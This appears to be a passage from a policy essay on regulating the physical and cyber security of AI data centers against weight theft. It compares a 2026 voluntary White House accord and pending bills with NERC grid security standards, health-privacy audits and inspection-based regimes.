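On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. On December 3 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

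It is not yet clear whether those standards will cover buildings and hardware. If they do, the accord could bring auditors into some of the largest AI sites sooner than any bill would. The companies would still choose and pay their auditors, and a company that broke its promise would face no fine under the accord.

The electricity industry tried voluntary rules for decades. After a 1965 blackout that affected about 30 million people, utilities set up the organization that became NERC. Mitch and colleagues report that some companies did not fully follow NERC's standards because it could not compel them to. After the much larger blackout of 2003, Congress made the standards mandatory.

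Three AI bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| Bill | What it would add |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A regulator and evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
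| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against others |

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. All three bills focus on models and their developers, so a separate building owner might be affected only through its contract with the tenant. Approval before release would also come too late to protect weights stolen during training. A bill aimed at sites would need to apply during training and name both the owner and the operator.

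Mitch and colleagues outline a stronger model, in which Congress would require developers of high-risk systems to meet security standards. Inspectors would visit, government teams would try to break in, and the regulator could suspend operations. The researchers expect this model to provide the most security at the highest cost. An industry certification scheme would be cheaper, but companies could choose not to join.

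### Four objections

Critics of mandatory standards worry that companies will produce documents instead of security, and this has happened when nobody checked. In health care, the government at first relied on companies' own assessments, and later audits found that many lacked basic safeguards for patient records. Outside checks can also fail. Mitch and colleagues cite a study of the payment card industry in which some approved scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. These failures are more a reason to improve inspections, including by holding some at short notice, than a reason to reject standards.

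Inspections need enough staff. The office that enforces US health privacy rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60, while complaints and breaches rose. AI sites are few enough for a small staff to inspect. Epoch AI lists 99, so a team of five inspectors that spent two weeks at each could visit all of them in about four years, and four such teams could do it in one.

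Rules can also fall behind the hardware. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and the legal authority for its chemical security program expired in 2023. AI hardware changes much faster. *GPUThor* defeated error correction on workstation GPUs in 2026, only a year after a rule requiring it would have looked like a complete answer to Rowhammer. A law should therefore set the goal and let an agency revise the list of technical requirements, with a fixed date for each review.

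Large companies can afford security measures more easily. If the measures cost $20 million at any site (an assumed figure), they would add 0.06 percent to the $32 billion cost of Abilene but 10 percent to the cost of a $200 million site. Small providers had trouble completing the risk assessments required by HIPAA, the health privacy law. Regulators can reduce this burden by applying strict rules only to sites that hold dangerous models or very large numbers of accelerators. A small site that holds a copy of a frontier model would still need strong protection, because a thief could steal the same weights there as from a large site.

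The last worry is that strict rules will drive construction abroad. A standard that applied only inside the United States would give companies some reason to build elsewhere, though power and permits often matter more than the cost of security. Export conditions could reduce that incentive by requiring foreign sites that use American chips to meet the same standard. These conditions would be less effective if buyers could get good enough chips from China. IAPS expects many sites to be built abroad anyway because of energy and permitting limits, and considers them especially vulnerable there.

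### Fixed rules or tested results

A security rule, like a rule for backup power, can prescribe a measure (keep BMCs on a separate network) or require an outcome (keep a criminal gang from copying the weights). The US grid's security standards, NERC CIP, have done both since they became mandatory in 2008.

NERC's early standards let utilities decide which of their assets were critical and therefore needed protection. In a 2009 survey, only about 29 percent of power plant owners and operators reported having even one critical asset. NERC's security chief publicly questioned the results, and NERC later set fixed criteria for which assets counted, such as a plant's generating capacity. Owners of AI sites would have the same incentive to decide that their models were not sensitive.

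Fixed deadlines are easy to audit, but they can be too slow when attackers are already using a flaw. For many grid systems, utilities have 35 days to check whether a new security update applies to them, and another 35 to install it or write a plan for reducing the risk. When attackers were using the AMI flaw, CISA gave federal agencies three weeks to act. A utility could have met its 70-day limit and still been exposed seven weeks longer than an agency that met CISA's deadline.

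Grid regulators also adopted a more flexible rule after gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a California substation in 2013. It requires owners to identify their most important substations, have an outsider review the choice, and write a protection plan for each. It does not prescribe specific measures such as walls or cameras, so it suits both desert and city substations.

Fines under the grid standards can exceed $1 million per violation per day. In 2019 NERC fined a utility, which the press identified as Duke Energy, $10 million for 127 violations. No hacker is publicly known to have caused a blackout in the United States, but that was also true before the standards existed, so the record doesn't show whether they have prevented attacks. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to determine which kind of regime gives the best security.

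Experience with the power grid favors using fixed rules to decide which sites are covered and to set a short list of basic requirements that an inspector can check in a day. The list could include a closed management network, a current list of firmware versions and a record of everyone who entered the secure areas. For other requirements, a regulator could test whether the site's security works by hiring a team to attack the site and try to steal a dummy file as large as the model.

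Such a test is affordable up to about SL3, where RAND assumes an attacker with ten people and $1 million. A site whose computing time is worth $1.75 billion a year could pay for one every year. Nobody will spend $1 billion to rehearse an SL5 attack, so at that level an inspector can only check whether the owner built what the design required.
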